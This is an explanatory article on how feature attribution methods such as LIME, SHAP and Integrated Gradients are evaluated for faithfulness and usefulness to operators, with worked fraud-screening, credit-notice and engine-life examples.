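# Evaluating feature attributions for decision support: faithfulness tests and usefulness to operators

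## What feature attributions are and how they reach an operator

A feature attribution is a list of numbers, one for each input (or feature) of a predictive model, that represent how much each input contributed to one prediction. Methods for computing attributions belong to explainable AI, the branch of machine learning that tries to make opaque models understandable. They exist because the most accurate models, such as deep neural networks and large ensembles of decision trees, are often too complicated for anyone to follow from input to output.

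In decision support, the person reading an attribution is usually an operator rather than the person who built the model. Operators are domain experts, such as fraud analysts, security analysts or air traffic controllers, who have to act on the system's output as part of their job. An attribution may misdescribe the model, or it may describe the model well but make no sense to the operator. Even an operator who understands it perfectly may decide no better than before. Researchers test for these failures in different ways, so a method can do well on one test and badly on another.

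### One payment, from inputs to decision

*On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2024) describes fraud screening at a large online merchant, an example that shows where an attribution fits in the decision process. The merchant's model is a random forest, which pools the outputs of many decision trees. It uses the details of a payment to score its fraud risk from 0 to 1000. The system automatically approves payments scoring below 500 and declines those above 617. In a data set of 231,362 transactions from the autumn of 2019, it approved 82.1 percent and declined 3.2 percent this way. Payments between 500 and 617 go to a human analyst, as do some others under merchant-specific rules.

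Thresholds turn the numerical score into a decision to approve, decline or review. A decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the decision changes. This system has one where the score reaches 500 and another where it passes 617.

In an invented example, an analyst receives an order that scores 560. The analyst sees the billing and shipping addresses, the items, the browser and device type, the location of the internet connection and the history of the card or account. The score, an attribution or both can appear beside these details. In *How can I choose an explainer?*, Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021) designed the attribution display for an earlier experiment on the same system. The model uses 111 features, but the display shows only the six with the largest contributions, in plain language (a time in seconds becomes a time in days). Features that pushed the score up towards fraud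 are marked in red, and those that pushed it down are marked in green.

The analyst then approves the order, rejects it or escalates it to a senior colleague. Approving a fraudulent order costs the merchant the goods, the refund and a surcharge from the card processor. Rejecting an honest customer risks losing the sale and perhaps the customer. Escalation is much more likely to lead to the right decision, but it takes time.

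Except in cases that the special rules pick out, attributions reach a person only when the score falls in the range where the model is least certain. The red and green entries explain the difference between 560 and some comparison score, but not the difference between 560 and 617 or whether the cardholder placed the order.

### How four methods produce their numbers

A feature's contribution is measured as a difference from a baseline, also called the reference, which is an input or collection of inputs that represents the feature being absent. The baseline might be all zeros, the average of the data or a sample of real past cases. The four methods below all write the score as a starting value plus one number per feature. They differ in the baseline they use and in how they divide the difference between the score and the starting value among the features.

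*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which approximates the model's behaviour near one case. LIME makes many copies of the case with some features switched off (a word deleted from a text, or a patch of an image greyed out), runs the model on each copy, and gives more weight to copies closer to the original. It then fits a linear formula with a limited number of features to the weighted results, and the coefficients are the attributions. For the fraud data, Jesus and colleagues gave LIME 100,000 past transactions as background and had it draw 5,000 altered copies. Because the copies are random, two runs on the same case can give different attributions. Ribeiro and colleagues concede that if the model is highly non-linear even close to the case, there may be no faithful linear explanation.

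SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) borrows from game theory, where the Shapley value divides a joint payoff among players. As Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, set it out, the calculation begins at a base value, the score one would expect knowing nothing about the case. It reveals the features one at a time and records how far the expected score moves at each step. The size of a step depends on which features came earlier, so SHAP averages over every possible order:

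$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

Here $F$ is the full set of features, $v(S)$ is the expected score when only the features in $S$ are known, and the fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the members of $S$ precede feature $i$. If the base value were 150, the 111 numbers for the order scoring 560 would sum to 410, though the six on the analyst's screen generally would not. Lundberg and Lee prove that only one additive attribution satisfies three conditions: the numbers add up to the score, a missing feature gets zero, and a feature whose effect grows never loses credit. The proof takes $v$ as given, which leaves a lot open, as Sarpong and Commey (2026) stress in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*. One can fill in the unknown features independently of the known ones, or only with values that plausibly occur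 alongside them, and when features are correlated the two choices generally give different SHAP values.

Integrated Gradients suits neural networks, for which a computer can easily calculate the gradient, the rate at which the score changes as one input changes slightly. The gradient at the case itself is a poor guide. If the score has already levelled off there, the gradient is zero even for a feature that drove the whole rise. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, therefore choose a baseline input $x'$, move from it to the actual input $x$ in a straight line, and accumulate the gradients on the way:

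$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x)=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial f(x'+\alpha(x-x'))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

The attributions sum to $f(x)-f(x')$, where $x'$ is the baseline. For images, the baseline is usually a black picture. This method would not work on the merchant's random forest, because the forest's score changes in jumps and has no useful gradient.

DeepLIFT (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017, *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*) also needs a neural network and a reference input. It compares each neuron's activation on the actual input with its activation on the reference, then passes the differences back from the output to the inputs, layer by layer. At each step it uses a multiplier, the contribution divided by the input's difference from its reference, which acts as a slope over a finite distance. The method needs only one backward pass, and the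 contributions again sum to the change in output. However, Sundararajan and colleagues point out that slopes over finite distances do not obey the chain rule, so two networks that compute the same function but are wired differently inside can receive different DeepLIFT attributions.

### Different lists for the same prediction

A small example shows how these methods differ. Suppose a model outputs the smaller of two inputs, $f=\min(x_1,x_2)$, like an alarm that rises only as high as the weaker of two warning signs. The score rises from 0 at the baseline (0, 0) to 1 for the case (1, 3). The methods divide that one point between the inputs as follows.

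| Method | Credit to $x_1=1$ | Credit to $x_2=3$ |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 1 | 0 |
| DeepLIFT, Rescale rule | 1 | 0 |
| DeepLIFT, RevealCancel rule | ½ | ½ |
| Shapley values | ½ | ½ |

On the straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 3), the first input is always the smaller, so only changes in that input affect the score, and Integrated Gradients gives it all the credit. In the Shapley calculation, the score rises by the full point when the second input is added. Each input is added second half the time, so they share the credit equally. Rescale and RevealCancel are alternative rules for passing differences through a non-linear neuron; RevealCancel handles positive and negative parts separately. The attributions in every row add up correctly. Sundararajan and colleagues, who proposed Integrated Gradients, one of the methods compared here, call it "somewhat subjective" to prefer one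 answer over the other.

Changing the baseline can have the same effect even when the method stays the same. Sarpong and Commey calculate Integrated Gradients at (1, 1) for a model that multiplies its two inputs. With a baseline of (0, 0), each input gets ½. With a baseline of (1, 0), the first gets nothing and the second gets 1, because only the second differs from the baseline. Koenen and Wright (2024), in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, find the same thing in simulated data with known effects. One of their features adds its own value, which averages 2, to the outcome. In a typical case, its attribution is about 2 when the baseline is zero but almost nothing when the baseline is the average. They argue that much of the disagreement between methods comes from such differences in what is being measured, and less from some explanations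 being worse than others.

Attribution methods also disagree in real systems. In the fraud experiment, Jesus and colleagues compared the six features that different methods picked for the same transactions. LIME and SHAP shared 41.0 percent of their features, or about two and a half out of six. SHAP and TreeInterpreter, a tool specific to tree models, shared 53.0 percent, while LIME and TreeInterpreter shared only 23.5 percent. LIME used just 34 of the 111 features across the whole experiment, and one feature appeared in 89.7 percent of its explanations, so an analyst using it would have seen much the same list each time.

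Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who use these tools at work, and 21 said they had often met conflicting explanations of the same prediction. One recalled a loan denial in which bankruptcy counted towards the denial in one explanation and against it in another. The researchers also ran six methods on four data sets and found that they often disagreed. But on images divided into patches, LIME and a version of SHAP ranked the patches very similarly (a rank correlation of 0.90).

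An operator therefore needs to know what the case is being compared with to read the numbers correctly, and choosing which list to display requires more information than the numbers provide. This does not show that attributions are arbitrary.

### Three criteria

The literature offers several standards for choosing between attribution lists, including faithfulness, plausibility and operational usefulness. Faithfulness, which some authors call fidelity or correctness, is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model does. Plausibility is how well the explanation matches what people expect or believe, regardless of what the model does. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) separates the two and calls conflating them dangerous, because an explanation that is convincing but inaccurate may be the worst case. Operational usefulness is how much an explanation improves operators'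 real decisions, measured by the goals of the work, such as losses avoided or time saved. Jesus and colleagues consider a method useful if it improves the joint performance of model and user.

Ribeiro and colleagues give an example of an attribution that is faithful but not plausible. They trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it reached 94 percent accuracy on held-out data. LIME attributed one of its predictions to words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. The attribution still fits the evidence about the classifier, which had learned from message headers. "Posting" occurred in 22 percent of the training examples, and 99 percent of those belonged to the atheism class.

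It is easy to build a system whose explanations tend to sound right but need not reflect how the model reached its decisions. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* describes one, in which a separate text generator learns from human-written explanations and attaches a similar one to each of the model's decisions.

An attribution can be correct and sensible without being useful. For example, it might point to a mismatch between billing and shipping addresses that the analyst had already noticed. This gives the analyst more to read without affecting their decision.

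An operator who sees a strange attribution is in a harder position than Ribeiro and colleagues, who had their training data to hand. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025), a review of 362 publications on evaluating explanations, notes that people cannot confidently tell whether an unexpected explanation comes from a flawed model or a flawed explanation method. A reassuring explanation is no safer, since a bad method can make a bad model look sensible. Faithfulness therefore needs a test separate from human approval, but nobody can observe a model's reasoning directly to compare it with an explanation. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), researchers instead use proxies that rest on different assumptions, the conclusions vary across tasks and models, and validating faithfulness remains an open problem.

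### Three levels of evaluation

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, sorted evaluations by who takes part and what they do, and later work has largely kept their scheme. A functionally-grounded evaluation computes a metric without involving people, and most faithfulness tests are of this kind. A human-grounded evaluation gives people, often without special expertise, a simplified task. In forward simulation, for example, participants see an input and an explanation and predict the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. An application-grounded evaluation measures how well domain experts do the real job, or something close to it. For the merchant, that means professional analysts deciding on real payments.

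Evaluation takes much more effort as it moves from computed metrics to experiments with people in real applications. A computer can score thousands of attributions overnight, whereas both fraud experiments had only the same three analysts. This probably helps explain why computed metrics are plentiful (Dembinsky and colleagues sort them into 41 groups) and why Amarasinghe and colleagues describe evaluations in real applications as rare. Doshi-Velez and Kim, however, considered computed metrics most appropriate once experiments with people had validated the kind of model or explanation in question.

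That condition assumes that results carry over from one level to another, and in 2017 they listed the links between levels as open problems. They imagined a large table of measured performance, with real tasks as rows and methods as columns, that researchers could use to learn which properties of an explanation matter for which tasks. Filling a single cell takes a full experiment in a real application. Jesus and colleagues have since argued that fidelity and similar properties reveal little about how much an explanation helps in a specific application, and Amarasinghe and colleagues have argued that performance on simplified tasks does not generalise to real ones.

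Passing a test at one level does not guarantee passing at the next. Even if a SHAP list accurately reflects how the model arrived at 560, it may not help an analyst anticipate what the model will do, and being able to anticipate the model may not help the analyst reduce the merchant's losses.

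## Tests that change the input and measure the score

Most computed tests of faithfulness alter some features of a case, run the model again and check whether the score changes as the attribution implies. If an attribution assigns most of a payment's fraud score to a foreign internet connection, hiding that feature should lower the score a lot. The tester does not need to see inside the model or know the perfect attribution. Most models need a value for every input, so testers usually "remove" a feature by replacing its value with another, such as zero or the average, and the choice of replacement can change the result.

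An invented fraud model with three features is small enough to check by hand. Each feature is a warning sign, equal to 1 if present and 0 if absent: $a$ is a connection from abroad, $b$ is a browser set to a foreign time zone, and $c$ is a new device.

$$f(a,b,c)=0.1+0.7\max(a,b)+0.1c$$

All three signs are present, so the score is 0.9. Removing a sign means setting it to 0, and with all three gone the score is 0.1. The signs $a$ and $b$ are redundant, because either one adds 0.7 and the other then adds nothing. The Shapley calculation splits that 0.7 equally, so $a$ and $b$ get 0.35 each, and it assigns 0.1 to $c$.

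In the formulas below, $f(x)$ is the score for the real case and $\phi_i$ is the attribution of feature $i$. For a set of features $S$, $x_{\setminus S}$ is the case with those features removed, and $x_S$ is the case with only those features kept.

### Deletion and insertion curves

To draw a deletion curve, the tester starts from the real case, removes the feature with the largest attribution, then the next largest, and so on, recording the score after each step. A good ranking makes the score collapse early, so a low average is a good result. An insertion curve starts from an empty case, with every feature at its replacement value, and the tester restores features in the same order. The score should now climb early, so a high average is good. If $S_k$ is the set of the $k$ top-ranked features and $L$ is the number of steps, then

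$$\mathrm{Del}=\frac{1}{L}\sum_{k=1}^{L}f(x_{\setminus S_k}),\qquad \mathrm{Ins}=\frac{1}{L}\sum_{k=1}^{L}f(x_{S_k}).$$

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) proposed this pair of tests for image classifiers in *RISE*, building on an earlier deletion procedure by Wojciech Samek and colleagues. They plot the probability of the predicted class against the share of pixels removed or restored, and report the area under the curve. They wanted a test that did not depend on human judgement, unlike the common method of checking whether the highlighted pixels fell inside a box that people had drawn around the object. A classifier might recognise a car partly from the road beneath it, and the box test would mark down an attribution that correctly highlighted the road.

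In the fraud example, the Shapley values rank $a$ and $b$ (in either order) above $c$. The table compares that ranking with one that puts $c$ second.

| Ranking | Scores during deletion | Average (low is good) | Scores during insertion | Average (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a, b, c$ | 0.9, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.40 | 0.8, 0.8, 0.9 | 0.83 |
| $a, c, b$ | 0.9, 0.8, 0.1 | 0.60 | 0.8, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.87 |

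The Shapley ranking does better on deletion because the score stays high until both $a$ and $b$ are removed. It does worse on insertion because $b$ adds nothing once $a$ is present, so $c$ is the better feature to add second.

Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating feature attribution methods in the image domain*, point out that inserting every feature from the most important down gives the same result as deleting every feature from the least important up. They mask at most 15 percent of the pixels, because heavily masked images look less like the model's training data. They also define a version of the test that counts how many features must be deleted before the predicted class changes, which tests the decision rather than the score.

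Stopping early makes the starting point important. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) favours deletion because its early steps stay close to the real image, whereas insertion starts from an arbitrary image, in this case solid black. Sharp maps also tend to do well on deletion, while spread-out maps do well on insertion because they add useful secondary detail sooner. The method introduced in that paper scores best on deletion, while RISE, which Petsiuk and colleagues introduced alongside the two tests, does especially well on insertion. Someone choosing a method from a published ranking should therefore check which test produced it.

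### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

An operator's display usually shows only a few features. Two tests from research on text classifiers apply directly to such a selection. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) defines them for a rationale, a set of words offered as the grounds for a prediction. Comprehensiveness is how far the score falls when the selected features are removed, and sufficiency is how far it falls when only those features are kept.

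$$\mathrm{Comp}(S)=f(x)-f(x_{\setminus S}),\qquad \mathrm{Suff}(S)=f(x)-f(x_S)$$

High comprehensiveness is good because it means the model depended on the selection. Sufficiency should be low, which means the selection alone produces nearly the same score. The name is confusing because a more sufficient selection gets a smaller number. Either value can be negative. Negative comprehensiveness means the model became more confident when the selection was removed.

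The fraud example gives these results:

| Selection | Score without it | Comprehensiveness | Score with only it | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\{a\}$ | 0.9 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| $\{c\}$ | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| $\{a,b\}$ | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| $\{a,c\}$ | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 |

The two tests rank $\{a\}$ and $\{c\}$ in opposite order. Removing the foreign connection changes nothing, because the time zone still triggers the same 0.7, so $\{a\}$ has the worst possible comprehensiveness for this model. But the foreign connection alone produces a score of 0.8, compared with 0.2 for the new device alone. The tests still conflict when two features are allowed, because $\{a,b\}$ is better on comprehensiveness and $\{a,c\}$ is better on sufficiency. Both sets of numbers are exact. An analyst needs the comprehensiveness column to find out whether clearing up one warning sign would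 lower the score, and the sufficiency column to find out whether a sign is serious on its own.

To apply these tests to a full list of attributions, someone has to decide how many features count as selected. DeYoung and colleagues first take as many words as human annotators marked on average in that data set. They also average over several cut-offs, the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 percent of words:

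$$\frac{1}{|B|+1}\sum_{k=0}^{|B|}\bigl[f(x)-f(x_{\setminus S_k})\bigr]$$

Here $|B|=5$ is the number of cut-offs, and $S_k$ holds the words up to the $k$-th. The same average works for sufficiency.

These values depend on the model as well as the attribution, so DeYoung and colleagues also report results for random rankings. On film reviews, LIME scored 0.187 on comprehensiveness and 0.093 on sufficiency, against 0.058 and 0.330 for random rankings. On a data set about whether one sentence follows from another, they ranked words by the model's attention weights, which a network uses to combine information from different words. This ranking did slightly better than random rankings on comprehensiveness (0.105 against 0.081) and worse on sufficiency (0.583 against 0.487). On medical trial reports, where the model predicted poorly, no method scored above 0.046 on comprehensiveness.

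LIME had the best results on both tests in six of the seven data sets. This is evidence for LIME, but the tests may favour it because both LIME and the tests work by deleting words.

### Infidelity and faithfulness correlation

Deletion curves use only the order of the features, and comprehensiveness uses only which features are selected. An attribution of 0.35, 0.35 and 0.1 can get the same results on these tests as one of 9, 8 and 0.01. Infidelity and faithfulness correlation use the attribution values themselves, treating them as a forecast of how far the score will move when the input changes.

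Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, define infidelity as the average squared error of that forecast. The tester draws a change $I$ at random, subtracts it from the input and compares the predicted change in the score with the actual one:

$$\mathrm{INFD}(\phi)=\mathbb{E}_{I}\Bigl[\bigl(I^{\top}\phi-[f(x)-f(x-I)]\bigr)^2\Bigr]$$

Zero is a perfect result. The product $I^{\top}\phi$ multiplies each feature's change by its attribution, so the attributions must be per unit of change. A SHAP-style contribution must first be divided by the feature's distance from its baseline. In the fraud example that distance is 1, so the Shapley values need no conversion.

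The tester chooses which changes to draw, and this choice largely determines which attribution does best. For any given set of changes, the attribution with the lowest infidelity is a least-squares fit of the score changes to the input changes:

$$\phi^{*}=\mathbb{E}\bigl[II^{\top}\bigr]^{-1}\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[I\,\bigl(f(x)-f(x-I)\bigr)\bigr]$$

Yeh and colleagues use this to prove that several familiar methods are each optimal for some kind of change. The gradient is best when the changes are tiny nudges to single features. Occlusion, which credits each feature with the drop in score that removing it causes, is best when each change sets one feature to zero. Shapley values are best when the changes remove random groups of features with a particular weighting. If the only change is to replace the whole input with the baseline, any method whose contributions add up to the full difference in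 score gets a perfect result, including Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT.

In the fraud example, occlusion gives the attributions 0, 0 and 0.1, since removing $a$ or $b$ alone doesn't change the score. If the tester removes one feature at a time, occlusion has an infidelity of 0 and the Shapley values have 0.082. With two at a time, occlusion has 0.163 and the Shapley values still have 0.082, so the order reverses. Images contain the same kind of redundancy on a large scale. Yeh and colleagues argue that removing scattered pixels destroys little information because their neighbours remain, and they suggest removing whole squares.

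Faithfulness correlation is a more forgiving version of the same idea. Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020), in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, fix a number of features $n$, remove many random sets of that size, and correlate the total attribution of each set with the drop in score that follows:

$$\mathrm{FC}(\phi)=\operatorname{corr}_{|S|=n}\Bigl(\sum_{i\in S}\phi_i,\; f(x)-f(x_{\setminus S})\Bigr)$$

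A correlation near 1 is good. Multiplying every attribution by ten would not change the correlation, although it would usually make the infidelity much worse. The choice of $n$ can strongly affect the result when features are redundant. In the fraud example with $n=1$, the Shapley values get a correlation of −1, the worst possible, because removing either feature with a large attribution causes no drop, while removing the one with a small attribution does. With $n=2$ they get +1, because removing $a$ and $b$ together causes by far the largest drop. The swing is exaggerated because the model has only three features, but the mechanism is the same in larger models.

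For models with more features, testers can try only a small sample of the possible sets. The merchant's fraud model has 111 features, so there are about 50 trillion ways to remove ten of them. Bhatt and colleagues warn that an estimate from such a sample may be inaccurate. Gevaert and colleagues use 100 random sets per image for a closely related test called Sensitivity-n. For large images, they remove random groups of segments instead of pixels, which makes 100 draws a more representative sample.

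A catalogue of evaluation metrics from the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI) groups these tests with completeness checks, which compare the sum of all attributions with the difference between the score and the baseline score. A completeness check can expose a faulty approximation, but Sarpong and Commey note that it is trivial for methods whose attributions add up to this difference by design.

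### Why the tests rank explanations differently

The reversals in the fraud example show what Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) call rank non-equivalence in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*. Two tests are rank-non-equivalent if, for some model and case, they rank some pair of explanations in strictly opposite order. The researchers prove that any two of infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness are rank-non-equivalent. Their proof uses one model with four on-off features and a score of 20 when all four are on. Removing a single feature lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 or 1, depending on which one is removed. They measure infidelity with these single removals, and sufficiency and comprehensiveness with the top two features of each attribution.

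| Attribution | Infidelity (low is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 28 | 14 | **19** |

Each attribution does best on one test. The one that perfectly predicts the effect of removing any single feature comes last on the other two tests. Switching a feature on never lowers the model's score, so the conflict between the tests does not depend on a feature's effect changing direction.

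Shanklin and colleagues divide a test into three parts to locate the source of such conflicts. The comparisons are the altered inputs that the tester sets against the real case. The assessment rule defines what to record for each comparison and which response counts in the explanation's favour. The aggregation rule combines these records into one number. They rewrite eight published tests in this form without changing how each test ranks explanations. The scheme does not cover tests that retrain the model.

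| Test | Comparisons | Assessment | Aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infidelity | Random changes to the input | Squared error of the predicted change | Mean |
| Faithfulness correlation | Random sets of $n$ features removed | Total attribution paired with the drop | Correlation |
| Comprehensiveness | The selected features removed | Drop in score (high is good) | One comparison |
| Sufficiency | Only the selected features kept | Drop in score (low is good) | One comparison |
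| Deletion | Growing sets of top features removed | Remaining score (low is good) | Mean |
| Insertion | Growing sets of top features restored | Score reached (high is good) | Mean |
| PGI | Random noise added to top features | Size of the change, up or down (high is good) | Mean |
| PGU | Random noise added to all other features | Size of the change, up or down (low is good) | Mean |

PGI and PGU, the prediction gaps on important and unimportant features, come from the OpenXAI benchmark. Unlike comprehensiveness, they count a change in either direction. Removing all six features on the merchant's display, some red and some green, could leave the score almost unchanged because their effects cancel. The display would then appear unfaithful under comprehensiveness even if each entry were correct.

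Shanklin and colleagues conclude that faithfulness is "incompletely specified". Everyone agrees that an explanation should describe the model accurately, but this can't be tested until it is clear what the explanation means, and a bare list of features leaves that open. One reader may take the list to mean that the score depends on these features, and another that these features are enough to produce it. Attributions can also be read as predicting how the score will change, as ranking the features, or just as picking out the top ones. On this view, more research on tests alone won't identify one correct test, and the choice has to be based on what people use the explanation for.

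### Which reasons to give for refusing credit

The researchers test this on a case where the law partly specifies what an explanation must contain. Under 1976 amendments to the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a US lender that refuses credit must send the applicant an adverse action notice stating the "principal reasons". Under the official interpretation of Regulation B, which implements the act, these reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, and the rules do not prescribe a single method for choosing the reasons.

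In 2022, Vijayan Nair and colleagues at Wells Fargo proposed a method for which the bank later filed a patent application. They group related features into factors that an applicant would recognise, such as credit history. They then compare the applicant's profile with that of an approved applicant and use Shapley values to divide the difference in score among the factors. The notice lists the factors with the largest shares. Shanklin and colleagues prove that the method ranks notices of equal length in the same order as a weighted form of faithfulness correlation, so it implicitly tests faithfulness.

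The legal setting can largely justify the choice of reference profile. A notice explains why the lender refused an application instead of approving it, which favours comparing the applicant with the standard for approval. One of the regulation's examples compares the applicant with people at or slightly above the passing score. The notice is also meant to teach applicants where they fell short, and comparing them with someone who barely qualified does this better than comparing them with an outstanding applicant. Nair and colleagues allow for such a reference, but their illustration uses a favourable profile at the 75th percentile of every predictor, which the legal setting supports less well.

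How to treat factors that act together remains an open question. Shanklin and colleagues imagine an applicant whose short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together add 4 to the log-odds of default (a rescaled probability), though neither adds anything alone. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, each independently. Shapley values assign 2 to each of the joint factors, so a notice listing the two largest reasons names late payments and inquiries. Yet correcting either the credit history or the credit use would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either named factor. If the figure for credit use were a reporting error, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

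Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone also fails in some cases. If a penalty applies whenever either of two factors is bad, and both are bad, correcting one leaves the penalty in place, so the method attributes none of the penalty to either factor. Signs $a$ and $b$ in the fraud example have this structure. The regulation requires the lender to disclose the principal reasons but does not specify how to rank reasons that share an effect.

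A detailed body of law settles one of the two choices the researchers examined, and they leave the assessment and aggregation rules for future work. Most decision-support displays have much less guidance. No regulation defines what the six red and green entries on a fraud analyst's screen mean, so the display's designer would have to decide that before choosing a test.

### Incomplete definitions or poor measurements

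Other researchers blame the metrics. Shanklin and colleagues quote a 2025 study by Miquel Miró-Nicolau and colleagues, which concluded that some faithfulness metrics "are not reliable enough to be used in real scenarios". In *The Directed Prediction Change* (2025), Iselborn, Dembinsky and colleagues make two specific complaints, based on experiments with credit records and skin lesion images.

They criticize infidelity as noisy because the tester samples the changes at random, so repeated runs give different results. On the skin images, the ranges for different attribution methods overlapped so much that the researchers needed 640 model evaluations for a reliable comparison, with a median running time of about 95 minutes. More computing power reduces this measurement noise.

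They also object that deletion-type tests rate gradients incorrectly. In a linear model the gradient is the list of the model's weights, which is as correct as an explanation can be, but a deletion-type test rated it about the same as random numbers. Suppose a feature has a weight of +2 and the applicant's value is one unit below average. The gradient is +2, so replacing the value with the average raises the score by 2. The deletion test counts this as an error because it assumes that removing a feature with a large positive attribution should lower the score. Iselborn and colleagues correct for this by multiplying each change in the score by the sign of the attribution and the sign of the change in the feature.

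With the correction, the gradient scores best on the linear models, but on the linear credit model, a SHAP method that the uncorrected test rates highly often scores worse than random numbers. Both attributions are correct for a linear model. The gradient describes the effect of a small increase in a feature, and SHAP describes how the case differs from an average one. The corrected test suits the first kind of description and the uncorrected test suits the second, which fits the view of Shanklin and colleagues better than the idea that the test is faulty.

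Noise cannot explain the conflicts in the fraud example or in the four-feature proof, because every number there is exact. In practice, noise can add to such conflicts, and a tester who finds that two metrics disagree can check for this by drawing more samples. If the disagreement persists, the metrics are probably measuring different things. Gevaert and colleagues found that this was common when they compared metrics across 14 attribution methods and eight image data sets. They also found that results on one data set did not necessarily hold on another, so they recommend rerunning the tests for each use. Sarpong and Commey advise reporting several different metrics and any disagreements between them.

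### Deletion tests on predictions of engine life

*Do RUL explanations hold up?* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) applies these tests to predictive maintenance. RUL stands for remaining useful life, the number of operating cycles an engine has left before it fails. The data come from C-MAPSS, a public NASA benchmark of simulated jet engines. Each input is a grid of sensor readings over 30 cycles, and the output is the predicted RUL. The target values are capped at 125 cycles. An attribution gives a number to each cell of the grid, and a maintenance engineer would see it as a heatmap.

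The researchers ranked the cells by the size of their attributions, set the top 5, 10, 20 and 40 percent to zero, and measured the absolute change in the prediction. They also ran the insertion test, starting from a grid of zeros. The table shows the results at 20 percent for 40 test engines. The last column gives the rank correlation between the attributions for two networks that differed only in their random training seed.

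| Method | Change after deletion, in cycles (high is good) | Gap to the original prediction after insertion, in cycles (low is good) | Agreement between two trained networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 35.79 | 11.68 | 0.634 |
| Occlusion | 35.26 | 10.68 | 0.559 |
| Attention weights | 12.61 | 39.13 | not tested |

A shift of 35 cycles is large compared with the model's typical error of about 16 cycles, so the cells that Integrated Gradients and occlusion pick out clearly matter to its predictions. The two methods practically tied on this subset. On two harder subsets with six operating conditions, occlusion shifted the prediction more, by 60.8 cycles versus 41.5 for Integrated Gradients on one and 51.6 versus 35.1 on the other, though each subset's figures come from 20 engines and a single trained network.

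The poor result for attention is harder to interpret. The researchers computed attention weights on a Transformer and the other two attributions on an LSTM, so some of the gap between 12.61 and 35 cycles may reflect how the two networks respond to missing data. Their attention maps also give every sensor the same weight at a given time, so they could not have singled out an important sensor. Occlusion sets small patches to zero and records the effect, which is almost the same procedure as the deletion test. Unlike DeYoung and colleagues, the researchers report no random ranking for comparison, so it is unclear how far zeroing a random 20 percent of the cells would move the prediction.

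All three methods did very well on a different test, which added slight noise to the sensor readings. The rankings before and after had a correlation of about 0.98 for every method, including attention. A heatmap that barely changes under noise can therefore still highlight cells that have little effect on the prediction. Agreement between the two trained networks was lower, so routine retraining could change which sensors an engineer sees highlighted, even if the model's accuracy stays the same.

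Nguyen and colleagues recommend that any report meant to be read alongside a work order include the model's accuracy, a deletion curve for the chosen attribution method and the agreement between training runs. They advise against using attention weights to name a faulty sensor. No maintenance engineers took part in the study, so these recommendations are based only on how the models behaved.

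## How the tests fail and how they are checked

Replacing a feature with zero or its average can create a case that could never occur. Suppose the packets in a network connection have a mean length of 900 bytes and a maximum of 1,400. A deletion test might replace the maximum with the average maximum across the data, which could be 600 bytes. The record's maximum packet length would then be below its mean. No traffic can produce such a record, so the model never trained on anything like it. The model still outputs a score, and the test treats the whole change in score as evidence about the feature. Some of that change may be an arbitrary reaction to an impossible input, and the test result can't show how much.

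The invented fraud model shows how much a test can depend on such inputs. Suppose that in the merchant's data a connection from abroad ($a$) and a foreign time zone ($b$) always occur together. Three different models would then give every real payment the same score:

$$0.1+0.7\max(a,b)+0.1c,\qquad 0.1+0.7a+0.1c,\qquad 0.1+0.7b+0.1c$$

Training could produce any of the three models, because they give the same score to every past payment. Yet removing $a$ alone lowers the score by 0.7 in the second model and leaves it unchanged in the other two. Whether this is a flaw in the test depends on what people want to know. An engineer who expects fraudsters to start setting their browsers to the cardholder's time zone needs to know which model is running. For an analyst handling payments like those in the data, the difference never affects a score.

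### Retraining after removal

In 2019 Sara Hooker and colleagues proposed an early remedy called remove-and-retrain, or ROAR. Katakam (2026), in *AGOP-IxG*, applies it in five steps:

1. Compute attributions for the training cases.
2. Average them into one overall ranking of the features.
3. Replace the top-ranked features with their means in both the training data and the test data.
4. Train a new model from scratch.
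5. Measure its accuracy.

If a ranking is good, accuracy should fall quickly as the tester removes features in ranked order. When the tester trains a new model on data containing the replacement values, those values are no longer outside the model's training distribution.

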